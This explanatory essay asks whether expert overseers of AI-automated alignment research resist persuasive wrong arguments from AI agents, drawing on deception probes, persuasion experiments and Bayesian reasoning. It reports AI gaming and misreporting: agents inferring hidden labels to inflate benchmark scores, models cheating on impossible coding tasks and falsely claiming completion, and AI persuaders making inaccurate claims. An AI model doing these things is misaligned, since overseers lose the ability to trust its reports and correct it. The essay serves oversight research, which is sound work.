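# Why domain expertise may protect less on unsettled research questions than on settled facts

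## What the claim says and where the question arises

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. AI systems now carry out a growing share of this research. They write code, run experiments and, in some projects, choose what to try next, while a researcher who knows the field directs or reviews the work. Part of this expert overseer's job is to avoid being persuaded by bad arguments, and knowledge of the field ought to help with that.

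The claim is that expertise protects less against persuasive arguments for false conclusions on open research questions than on established facts. An expert who knows the answer can reject such an argument because its conclusion is false, but where nobody knows the answer, the expert has to judge the argument by other means, which may fail.

A group of AI agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) may be some days into a research problem when the human overseer reads the results and decides to stop or redirect the work, and an agent argues for reversing the decision. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches an early stage of automation in which humans set the targets and research directions and agents do fairly open-ended work beneath them, so humans would still make decisions of this kind. The agent may be right, but the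 exchange can be risky even if it isn't plotting anything, because it ran the experiments and has the details to hand, and AI systems have out-persuaded skilled humans in experiments.

Agents are already good enough for that last possibility to matter. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Choosing the next research step is harder to score. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, recounts an internal Anthropic test built on 129 real research moments at which a human had gone somewhat off course. A judge compared the human's actual next step with one proposed by a Claude model, and preferred the model's in 51% of cases for Claude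 Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The selection of moments favored the model, and the judge was itself a Claude model, so the percentages measure the judge's preference, not which step would have worked better. They still give some reason to think that an overseer who always overruled the agent would lose good advice.

### A probe for deception, in two versions

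Suppose a team has been building a probe to detect deception. A probe is a classifier that labels text honest or deceptive using a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. The team wants to detect strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model that was good enough at this would be very hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour, so the team wants to look inside the model. After some months of work on small models, the overseer drops the project and gives its computing budget to something else. The agent that ran the experiments argues for continuing.

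In version A the agent's case rests on a statistical claim. The probe flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and only 5% of honest ones, and so, the agent argues, a flagged transcript is 95% likely to be deceptive, which makes the probe ready for use. The overseer knows that this is false, because the reliability of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, then out of 100,000 transcripts the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than two alarms in a hundred are right. However well the agent writes, the overseer can put a finger on the step that fails. (The project might still deserve to continue for some other reason, but this argument does not supply one.)

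In version B, the agent's statistics are correct. The agent argues that the probe did better on each larger model the team tried, that this trend will continue, and that the team should therefore keep building the probe for the later, larger models where they will need it. Nobody knows whether results from small models will hold for those models, some of which do not exist yet.

Some of the evidence available to the overseer in version B favours the agent. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on models of different sizes. The probes did no better than chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. A team that tested only the smallest model would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth,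 Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a training scheme in which a lie detector picks out responses for closer review. They had regarded the effect of scale as an open question, since a larger model should give a better detector but might also learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion.

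The same experiments also give the overseer reason for doubt. False alarms could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training data differed from the data on which the team then used it, and a new generation of models may well introduce such differences. Smith and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. Testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that are certainly strategic deception, and they argue that the field does not have them. Their claim is that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple cases work on the serious ones, not that the probes will fail there. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid many of these difficulties, though by their own account not all, by targeting statements that a model believes to be false instead of deceptive intent. Their probes, too, improved with model size. An informed overseer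 could therefore lean either way on version B.

### What counts as protection

The two versions differ in whether experts already have an established answer against which the judgement can be checked. *Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the judgement being tested. A *settled fact* is an answer that the field has established and its experts know, like the arithmetic of false alarms. An *unsettled question* is one to which the experts do not yet have an established answer. There can be plenty of evidence about it, as in version B, and it can become settled later. A question is not unsettled just because one expert has forgotten a textbook result, since the answer exists and a colleague can supply it.

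*Feedback* is information that shows, after a judgement is made, whether it was right. In version A the overseer can get it within minutes by working through the numbers or counting alarms on a test set. In version B it arrives only when someone trains a larger model and tests the probe on it using trustworthy examples of deception. If the overseer's decision to drop the project stands, there may be no feedback at all, because nobody does the work that would have shown the decision was a mistake.

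*Protection* is the ability to reject arguments for wrong conclusions while still accepting arguments for right ones. Refusing to move at all does not count. Take an overseer who hears ten arguments for reversing a decision, five of them for a right conclusion and five for a wrong one. If she accepts all five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, she has judged nine of the ten correctly. A colleague who never reverses anything will never fall for a bad argument, and gets five of the ten wrong. One can put a rough number on this by subtracting the share of wrong arguments a person accepts from the share of right ones:

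$$\text{protection} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right conclusion}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong conclusion})$$

The first overseer scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Her stubborn colleague scores zero, and so would someone who agreed with everything.

### Three things "protects less" could mean

The claim that expertise protects less on unsettled questions can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

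The claim may mean that experts make more errors on unsettled questions. For example, after hearing a persuasive argument for the wrong side, experts might still answer 95 out of 100 settled questions correctly, but only 75 out of 100 unsettled ones, scored once the answers are known. Their error rate would be five times as high on the unsettled questions. This reading bears most directly on safety, because an overseer's error lets a bad decision through whether or not someone else would have done worse.

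They may instead mean that experts lose some of their *expert advantage*, which is how much better experts do than non-experts on the same question. If non-experts got 60 of the settled questions right and 40 of the unsettled ones, the advantage would be 35 points in both cases, and expertise would help as much on unsettled questions as on settled ones even though experts made more errors on them. If non-experts got 72 of the unsettled ones right, the advantage would shrink to 3 points. A laboratory should keep its experts in charge and give them additional checks if the advantage is intact, but hiring more experts to review the agents' arguments would help very little if it is nearly gone.

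Or they may mean that experts change their minds more. This is evidence of failure only when ground truth shows which direction they moved. On a settled fact the expert starts from the right answer, so every move away from it is an error, and an experimenter can count the moves. On an unsettled question the expert may start from the wrong answer. If the overseer had dropped the probe because it performed at chance on a very small model, and the agent had talked her into trying a larger one, the results of Boxo and colleagues suggest that she would have been right to give way. Someone who is unsure should also move further on the same evidence than someone who has good reason to be sure. Experts who recognised the limits of their knowledge would therefore shift more on version B than on version A, even if their judgement were faultless.

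The claim is hard to test because nobody yet knows the right answer to an unsettled question, so researchers have to use stand-ins. Bowkis and colleagues propose two. One is tasks that a domain expert can check and a non-expert cannot. The other is research problems that people have solved too recently for the AI system to have seen the results in training. Both supply an answer to score against. But the first tests non-experts on questions that experts can answer, so applying the results to experts facing questions that nobody can answer requires a further inference.

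### Which research decisions anyone can check

How much this matters depends on how often an overseer of alignment research is in version B's position. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum. At one end are *crisp tasks*, where success can be verified and experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria for success, and competent judges may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy (people are good at telling whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule). A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, and these are the tasks where they expect an agent's errors to slip past review. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes work that people can evaluate through experimental feedback or formal methods from what he calls conceptual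 alignment research.

Bugs in code are among the most clear-cut problems in research. If the overseer suspects that a script has let test examples leak into the training data, she can search for the overlap, remove it and run the script again. The agent may argue eloquently that there is no leak, but the result of her search doesn't depend on how well it argues.

A score on a fixed metric is nearly as easy to check, and here agents have done alignment research with little human direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues call it "outcome-gradable", because one number says how well a method did. That number, the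 performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the trained student with its weak teacher and with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the items right, the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. On a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran their own experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit their results to a server for scoring.

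The score of 0.97 somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test. Some agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, and the researchers had foreseen none of the agents' tricks. Results on tasks that the agents had not worked on are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model than the ones in the experiment, the improvement was within the noise. They suspect a fault in how they applied it. They also warn that ideas found on small models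 might not carry over to large ones, so the question of version B arises even in a project with an unusually clean metric. But once somebody tries a method on a particular model, the score settles whether it works there, and nobody has to persuade an overseer.

Later work has widened the range of research questions whose answers can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and scored every method on public benchmarks. The best methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers chose such failures partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine whether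 a fix worked.

Somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues name MASK, a test in which a model comes under pressure to lie, as an example of a public benchmark for deception. Running MASK shows whether a training method raises a model's score, but it is much less clear whether the score reflects honesty. Smith and colleagues take one of their problem cases from MASK. A model that a prompt places in a fictional scenario may say false things because it is trying to mislead someone, or because it has read the prompt as an invitation to play a part. Its words can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires saying something about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues argue that this is difficult at best and may sometimes have no determinate answer. If an agent argued that a given evaluation measures honesty, the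 overseer would have no known answer to check that claim against.

Decisions about which research directions deserve staff are even harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks, since it means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Feedback on such a choice can take years, and the directions that a laboratory turns down usually produce none. Chen and colleagues tested a narrower kind of choice, which was how to raise the score on benchmarks they had already picked. They started 30 runs from ideas supplied by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The experiment did not test how to divide staff between research topics, such as whether sycophancy deserves five researchers and deception ten.

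Alignment research regularly involves both kinds of decision, often within one project. Anthropic says that it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Anyone with the code and computing power can measure a method's PGR on that problem. But PGR doesn't measure how much a very small model teaching a somewhat larger one can reveal about humans supervising systems more capable than themselves, and the value of the work for alignment depends on that.

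## The argument from theory

### Two ways to resist a bad argument

An expert can resist a bad argument by checking its conclusion against what she already knows, or by checking its steps. The first check can work without the second. For example, a familiar trick proof starts by supposing that *a* equals *b* and, after a few lines of ordinary-looking algebra, arrives at 2 = 1. Anyone who can count rejects the conclusion at once. Finding the faulty step takes longer (one line divides both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero), but a reader who never finds it is still right to reject the proof, because an argument with a false conclusion must contain a mistake.

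Knowing that the conclusion is false also helps readers check the steps, because it gives them a reason to keep looking for the error. Someone who didn't know whether 2 equals 1 and found nothing wrong after reading the proof twice would probably stop checking and believe it.

On an unsettled question, an expert can look for flaws in the argument for a claim but cannot compare the claim with a known answer. In the example of the deception probe, the overseer can do both for the agent's claim about false alarms, but can only look for flaws in its argument about larger models. If she finds none, she cannot use a known answer to determine whether she missed one.

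The first check seldom disappears completely, though. A claim that nobody can test directly may still have testable consequences. If the agent argued that probes work equally well on models of every size, the overseer could reject that outright, since Boxo and colleagues found probes no better than chance on their smallest model. She may also know how often promising results on small models have failed to carry over to large ones, which gives her some idea of how likely the claim was before she heard any argument for it. So an expert on an unsettled question usually knows quite a lot, but she lacks a fact firm enough to justify rejecting an argument she can't fault.

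### What overconfidence costs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{looks convincing} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{looks convincing} \mid \text{false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, the evidence is that the expert has gone through an argument for the claim and found it convincing.

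Suppose, for illustration, that she finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, and 50% of arguments for false ones because she catches the flaw in the rest. When she finds an argument convincing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If she had given the claim a probability of 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 1.8:99, or about 2%. If she had given it 40%, they go from 2:3 to 3.6:3, or about 55%.

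Now suppose she believes she catches nine bad arguments in ten but really catches five. She will use a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the claim that started at 1% to about 8%, where she still rejects it, and the claim that started at 40% to about 86%. She may well restore the project's budget at 86%, although the argument only justified a probability close to 50%.

| Probability before the argument | After it, with the true ratio of 1.8 | After it, with an assumed ratio of 9 | Overstatement |
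|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 6.5 points |
| 5% | 8.7% | 32.1% | 23.5 points |
| 20% | 31.0% | 69.2% | 38.2 points |
| 40% | 54.5% | 85.7% | 31.2 points |
| 90% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 4.6 points |

In every row, she treats the argument as five times stronger evidence than it is. This does the most harm if she started at around 20%, and little harm if she was already nearly certain either way, except when a small probability is enough to act on. If the claim is that a model about to go into use has a dangerous fault, the difference between 2% and 8% could matter a great deal.

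This overconfidence also pushes her towards whatever the agent argues for, even though she rejects some of its arguments. Suppose there are many claims that each start at 40%, and 40% of them are true. An expert who knows her own error rate goes up to 55% when the argument convinces her and down to 12% when it doesn't. Across all the claims, her beliefs average 40%, as they should. The overconfident expert's beliefs average 59%. On claims that start at 1%, her average rises only to about 4%.

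The 50% in this example depends on the arguer as well as the listener. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could make up a false story that good. A superintelligence could, so the same story from one would be much weaker evidence. As an arguer improves, the share of false claims that it can make convincing rises from 50% towards 90%, the share for true claims, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. At a ratio of 1, a convincing argument carries no information, and the expert should stay at 40%. She may still go to 86% if she has spent her career among human colleagues whose bad arguments she usually caught and assumes that she'll do equally well with an AI agent. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence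 may be harder to get about an AI system.

A low starting probability doesn't protect the expert indefinitely, either. Three convincing arguments in a row, each with an assumed ratio of 9, would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 88%. With the true ratio of 1.8, they would raise it to less than 6%, even if they were independent. The expert is safer on most settled facts because she is much surer than 99% and can go back to the source of her certainty when someone challenges it. If she starts at one in a million, the same three arguments leave her below one in a thousand, even at the assumed ratio of 9. And an overseer who hears a third clever defence of the false-alarm claim can redo the multiplication.

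### How experts learn to judge arguments

All of this assumes that experts may overrate their ability to find flaws. Research on how people acquire good judgement gives one reason to expect this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined their disagreement about intuitive judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that it goes wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. They agreed that whether intuition works depends on two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities.

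Klein's fire commanders usually thought of only one plan. They ran through it in their heads and used it if it seemed to work, relying on patterns from more than a decade of experience. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. In both jobs people find out fairly soon whether they were right. Kahneman's formative experience came as a young man in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and left each interview convinced that he could tell how the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no value, but his feeling of insight into each new candidate was as strong as before. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

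An expert overseer works under both sorts of condition. She learns within minutes whether she was right about a bug, but may never learn whether she was right to drop a line of research. The two judgements can feel equally sound, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective experience is not a reliable guide to a judgement's accuracy. That would produce the error in the example above, where an expert who is good at catching some kinds of mistake is just as confident about kinds she has never had the chance to practise on. Kahneman and Klein's conclusions concern intuitive judgement, however, and an overseer can spend days analysing an argument on paper. That should help, though she still has to rely on intuition to decide which steps look weak enough to deserve the time.

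Experts don't automatically apply settled knowledge either. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various psychological experiments. Those who followed their intuition got it wrong, failing to apply rules they certainly knew. But because those rules existed, the study could lead to a practical recommendation, which was to calculate the sample size instead of guessing it. On an unsettled question, experts often have no such calculation to use.

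Experts are also harder to identify on unsettled questions. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their standing among colleagues, provided that standing reflects a history of success. In alignment research, as Carlsmith notes, people disagree about which existing work is any good, so it is unclear whose opinion should determine who counts as a top expert.

The sociologist Stephen Cole drew this distinction within a single science, between its core, the small set of theories, methods and model examples that nearly everyone in the field accepts, and its research frontier, where colleagues are still arguing about new work. In *The Hierarchy of the sciences?*, Cole (1983) brought together seven years of his own studies comparing the natural and social sciences. The differences he found were smaller than the usual view, that natural scientists agree with one another and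 social scientists don't, would suggest. An experiment he published with Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon in 1981 supported this finding. They sent 150 research proposals in solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics to new reviewers, and the Coles concluded that a different but equally qualified panel would have reversed perhaps 25 to 30% of the funding decisions. Physicists' agreement on what is in their textbooks gives them only limited help in judging a new proposal.

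McFarland and co-authors later analysed the text of published articles and did find consistent differences between the hard sciences and the social sciences on measures that included consensus. A larger core of established facts probably helps at the frontier too, since there are more facts that a false claim might contradict. Alignment research is a young field with few established facts.

### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find

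Experts have often misjudged unsettled questions, and science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in it without supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Good judgement at the outset would have saved some time, but physicists could manage without it because they kept building on the idea until it failed. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

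Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment research can't count on timely feedback. Researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something harmful in actual use, but they can't safely find out by deploying it and watching. So they study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes, and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about. These judgements feed into what Bowkis and colleagues call an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI agents is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. In most research, late feedback wastes time and money, but here it could come after the system has done harm.

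None of this requires an agent to sabotage the research, only to make mistakes that its reviewers miss.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model has no hidden objective, but that all rest on the same theory of how such models behave. Suppose each paper alone has a ratio of 1.8, as in the earlier example. If the papers were independent, their combined ratio would be about 357, enough to move an expert from 40% to more than 99%. If they all depend on the shared theory so completely that the first paper already contains all the evidence in the other nine, the combined ratio is still 1.8, and she should move only to 55%. Real cases fall somewhere in between. To know where, she has to know how the papers' weaknesses are related, and some of the connections may be ones nobody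 has thought of.

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find. Their most persuasive reason is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the people judging it. If reviewers reliably notice faulty statistics but seldom notice a badly chosen comparison, training will reduce the faulty statistics but not the bad comparisons. A reviewer who used to catch half of the errors will then catch a smaller share of those that remain, even though she is no worse at her job. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability that a false claim looks convincing has gone up, and she may have no way of noticing.

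Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because a person wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden objectives as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents that share weights and training data are more likely to repeat one another's errors than separate human researchers are. They also produce a lot of work, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Later, agents may start to design the metrics that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one metric would then spread to all the research built on it. The solution for a very advanced system might depend on arguments that no human can follow.

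The evidence for the comparison with human research is weaker than the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests from the spring of 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such tasks in 29% of cases. These figures show that agents misbehave fairly often when a task is too hard for them, but not that reviewers are fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The argument needs a comparison of how many errors reviewers find in human work and in AI work of similar difficulty, which the paper does not offer. Some of the reasons could turn out to be weak. Once somebody has spotted a revealing file name, for instance, every laboratory can search for others automatically, and a mistake that no human would make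 may be rather easy to notice. The argument about training is harder to rebut, because it applies to whichever errors reviewers miss.

### How often an experiment can replace the argument

Carlsmith is more hopeful, at least about a large part of the field. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some projects have a single number to improve, like the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment. In what he calls *normal science*, such as biology or physics, people ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it, and what to try next. They have still answered them well, making a lot of clear progress and reaching wide agreement among recognised experts. He credits this to experiments, which repeatedly test ideas against data, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Research seems to him harder to evaluate where these are scarce, as in economics,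 where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, people can only think about the question and argue, and their record is much worse.

He classes much of alignment research as normal science. His examples include the finding that language models become misaligned after further training on insecure code, and a study of whether auditing techniques can uncover a model's hidden objectives. He thinks alignment researchers are in some ways better placed than biologists, because they can read and alter the internals of the models they study, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer.

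If this is right, an overseer faced with a persuasive argument often has a third option, which is to ask for an experiment. She doesn't need to decide whether the agent's reasoning about the probe is sound if the team can train the probe on a somewhat larger model by Friday. This isn't always possible, because the experiment may be too expensive or the larger model may not exist. Unsettled questions therefore range from ones that would take a week to settle to ones that nobody knows how to test.

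One objection is that normal science also relies on conceptual work. Suppose one group of researchers reports that nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb a neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries signals between them), while another group reports 10. Each group repeats its experiment and gets the same number. The first group might have timed how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and assumed that the cells had reabsorbed it, when most of it had drifted away. More data of the same kind would never reveal this. Somebody has to notice that the experiment didn't measure what its designers thought it did. Studies of deception in AI models are surely open to the same sort of mistake.

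Carlsmith has a partial answer, because he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the neurotransmitter drifted away, an experimenter can find out whether it did.

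This works much better when the agent points to a specific problem than when it reports that there are none. If the agent says a study has a hidden assumption, the overseer can check. But if it says the study is fine, she would have to search for everything it might have missed, which is roughly the job she had hoped to delegate. The agent that wants to continue with the probe makes this second kind of claim whenever it assures her that it hasn't missed any important difference between small and large models.

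Bowkis and colleagues add that even tasks that look well defined involve many small judgement calls. Agents searching for situations in which a model misbehaves have to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. An empirical project may still contain dozens of decisions that no experiment has checked.

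The two sides are closer than they first appear. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that nobody needs a major conceptual breakthrough to build an AI system that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best humans. But he accepts that any adequate argument for that system's safety would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. That is close to the task that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. They disagree about how much can be done by experiment before anyone has to make that judgement, and whether the experiments will make people better at it. Carlsmith thinks they could, and suggests, among other things, planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them unaided, and testing which kinds of AI assistance help.

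His case for optimism is therefore about how often an overseer has only the argument to go on, not how well protected she is when that happens.

### What is left of the expert advantage

The reasoning so far supports the first of the three readings of "protects less": experts should make more errors on unsettled questions, because they lose one of their two defences, checking the conclusion against a known answer. They don't necessarily lose their advantage over non-experts, who can't make that check either. On an unsettled question, that advantage depends on who is better at checking the steps. This should be the expert, because she knows which statistical test suits the data and which results other laboratories failed to reproduce.

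Suppose that everybody accepts an argument if they can find no flaw in it. On an unsettled question, the expert again accepts 90% of the arguments for right conclusions and 50% of those for wrong ones, which gives her a protection score of 0.4. A non-expert who accepts 90% and 75% scores 0.15. On settled facts that only experts know, the expert scores close to 1, while the non-expert still scores 0.15 because he can judge only the steps of the argument in both cases. The expert advantage is then about 0.85 on settled facts and 0.25 on unsettled questions. The latter would fall to zero only if the expert were no better than the non-expert at finding flaws.

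The expert's advantage could even be larger on unsettled questions than on settled facts, if the settled facts are ones that non-experts also know or can easily check. Expertise doesn't help anyone reject a proof that 2 = 1, because everybody already knows that the conclusion is false. If the expert and the non-expert both know the answer, or can look it up in a minute, both will score close to 1 and the expert will have almost no advantage. She may still have one on an unsettled question in the same field. So the theory does not determine how the expert advantage changes, because that depends on which settled facts are used for comparison and on how good experts are at finding flaws.

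Changing her mind more on unsettled questions is also not necessarily a mistake. With the true ratio, she moved 15 points on the claim at 40% and less than one point on the claim at 1%, and both changes were exactly as large as the evidence justified.

If the expert overrates her own checking, she can lose the benefit of her expertise. One way to score stated probabilities is to square each one's distance from the outcome (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if it proves false) and average the squares over many claims. Lower scores are better. On claims of which 40% are true, a person who ignores every argument and always answers 40% scores 0.24. The non-expert who catches a quarter of the bad arguments, and knows it, scores 0.23. The expert who catches half of them but believes she catches nine in ten scores 0.26, which is worse than ignoring every argument. Her overconfidence adds about 0.065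 to her score on these claims, roughly thirty times the 0.002 or so it adds on claims of which 1% are true. If she knew that she catches only half of the bad arguments, and used the ratio of 1.8, she would score 0.20, the best of the four, without learning anything more about her field.

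## Experiments on persuasion by AI systems

An experiment can measure how many bad arguments people catch only if the experimenter knows which arguments are bad. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, nobody knows this because the participants discuss political opinions. Those experiments mainly show how far an AI system can move people and how it does so. Researchers have instead used quiz questions and medical cases to count listeners' mistakes.

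### Expert persuaders against an AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against people who persuade competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, and preregistered their analysis plans. In the first three, each participant rated a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

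The experts in this study tried to persuade members of the public who had signed up for online surveys, so the study did not test whether knowledge of a field protects a listener.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
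| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

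In the fourth experiment, the AI and human canvassers tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. They raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by 21p.

The AI's lead seems to come from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions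 moved.

This doesn't prove that the claims themselves were persuasive, since the restriction also made the AI slower and less wordy. But when Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. They can't yet tell why. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

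An overseer can take more time than these participants, whose conversations ended if either side was inactive for four minutes. She can put the agent's message aside and check its claims one at a time. If the AI's edge comes mostly from how fast it produces claims, slowing the exchange should remove much of that edge. But slowing it will be hard if several agents are each sending her dozens of claims a day.

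Among participants who had opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. None of these shifts counts as a mistake, because questions about UK policy have no established correct answers. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading is probably less reassuring in research than in politics, because an overseer may act on an argument the same day.

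In the study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The smaller lead could mean that knowledge protected people from the AI, but it could also mean that the AI moved everyone equally and the human persuaders did better with well-informed listeners.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If people respond to the number of claims, it matters whether the claims are true. Some of the same researchers had studied this a year earlier in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, then used another language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of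 0.84).

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight instructions was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinions 27% further than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. With that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

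When the researchers combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction and training, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

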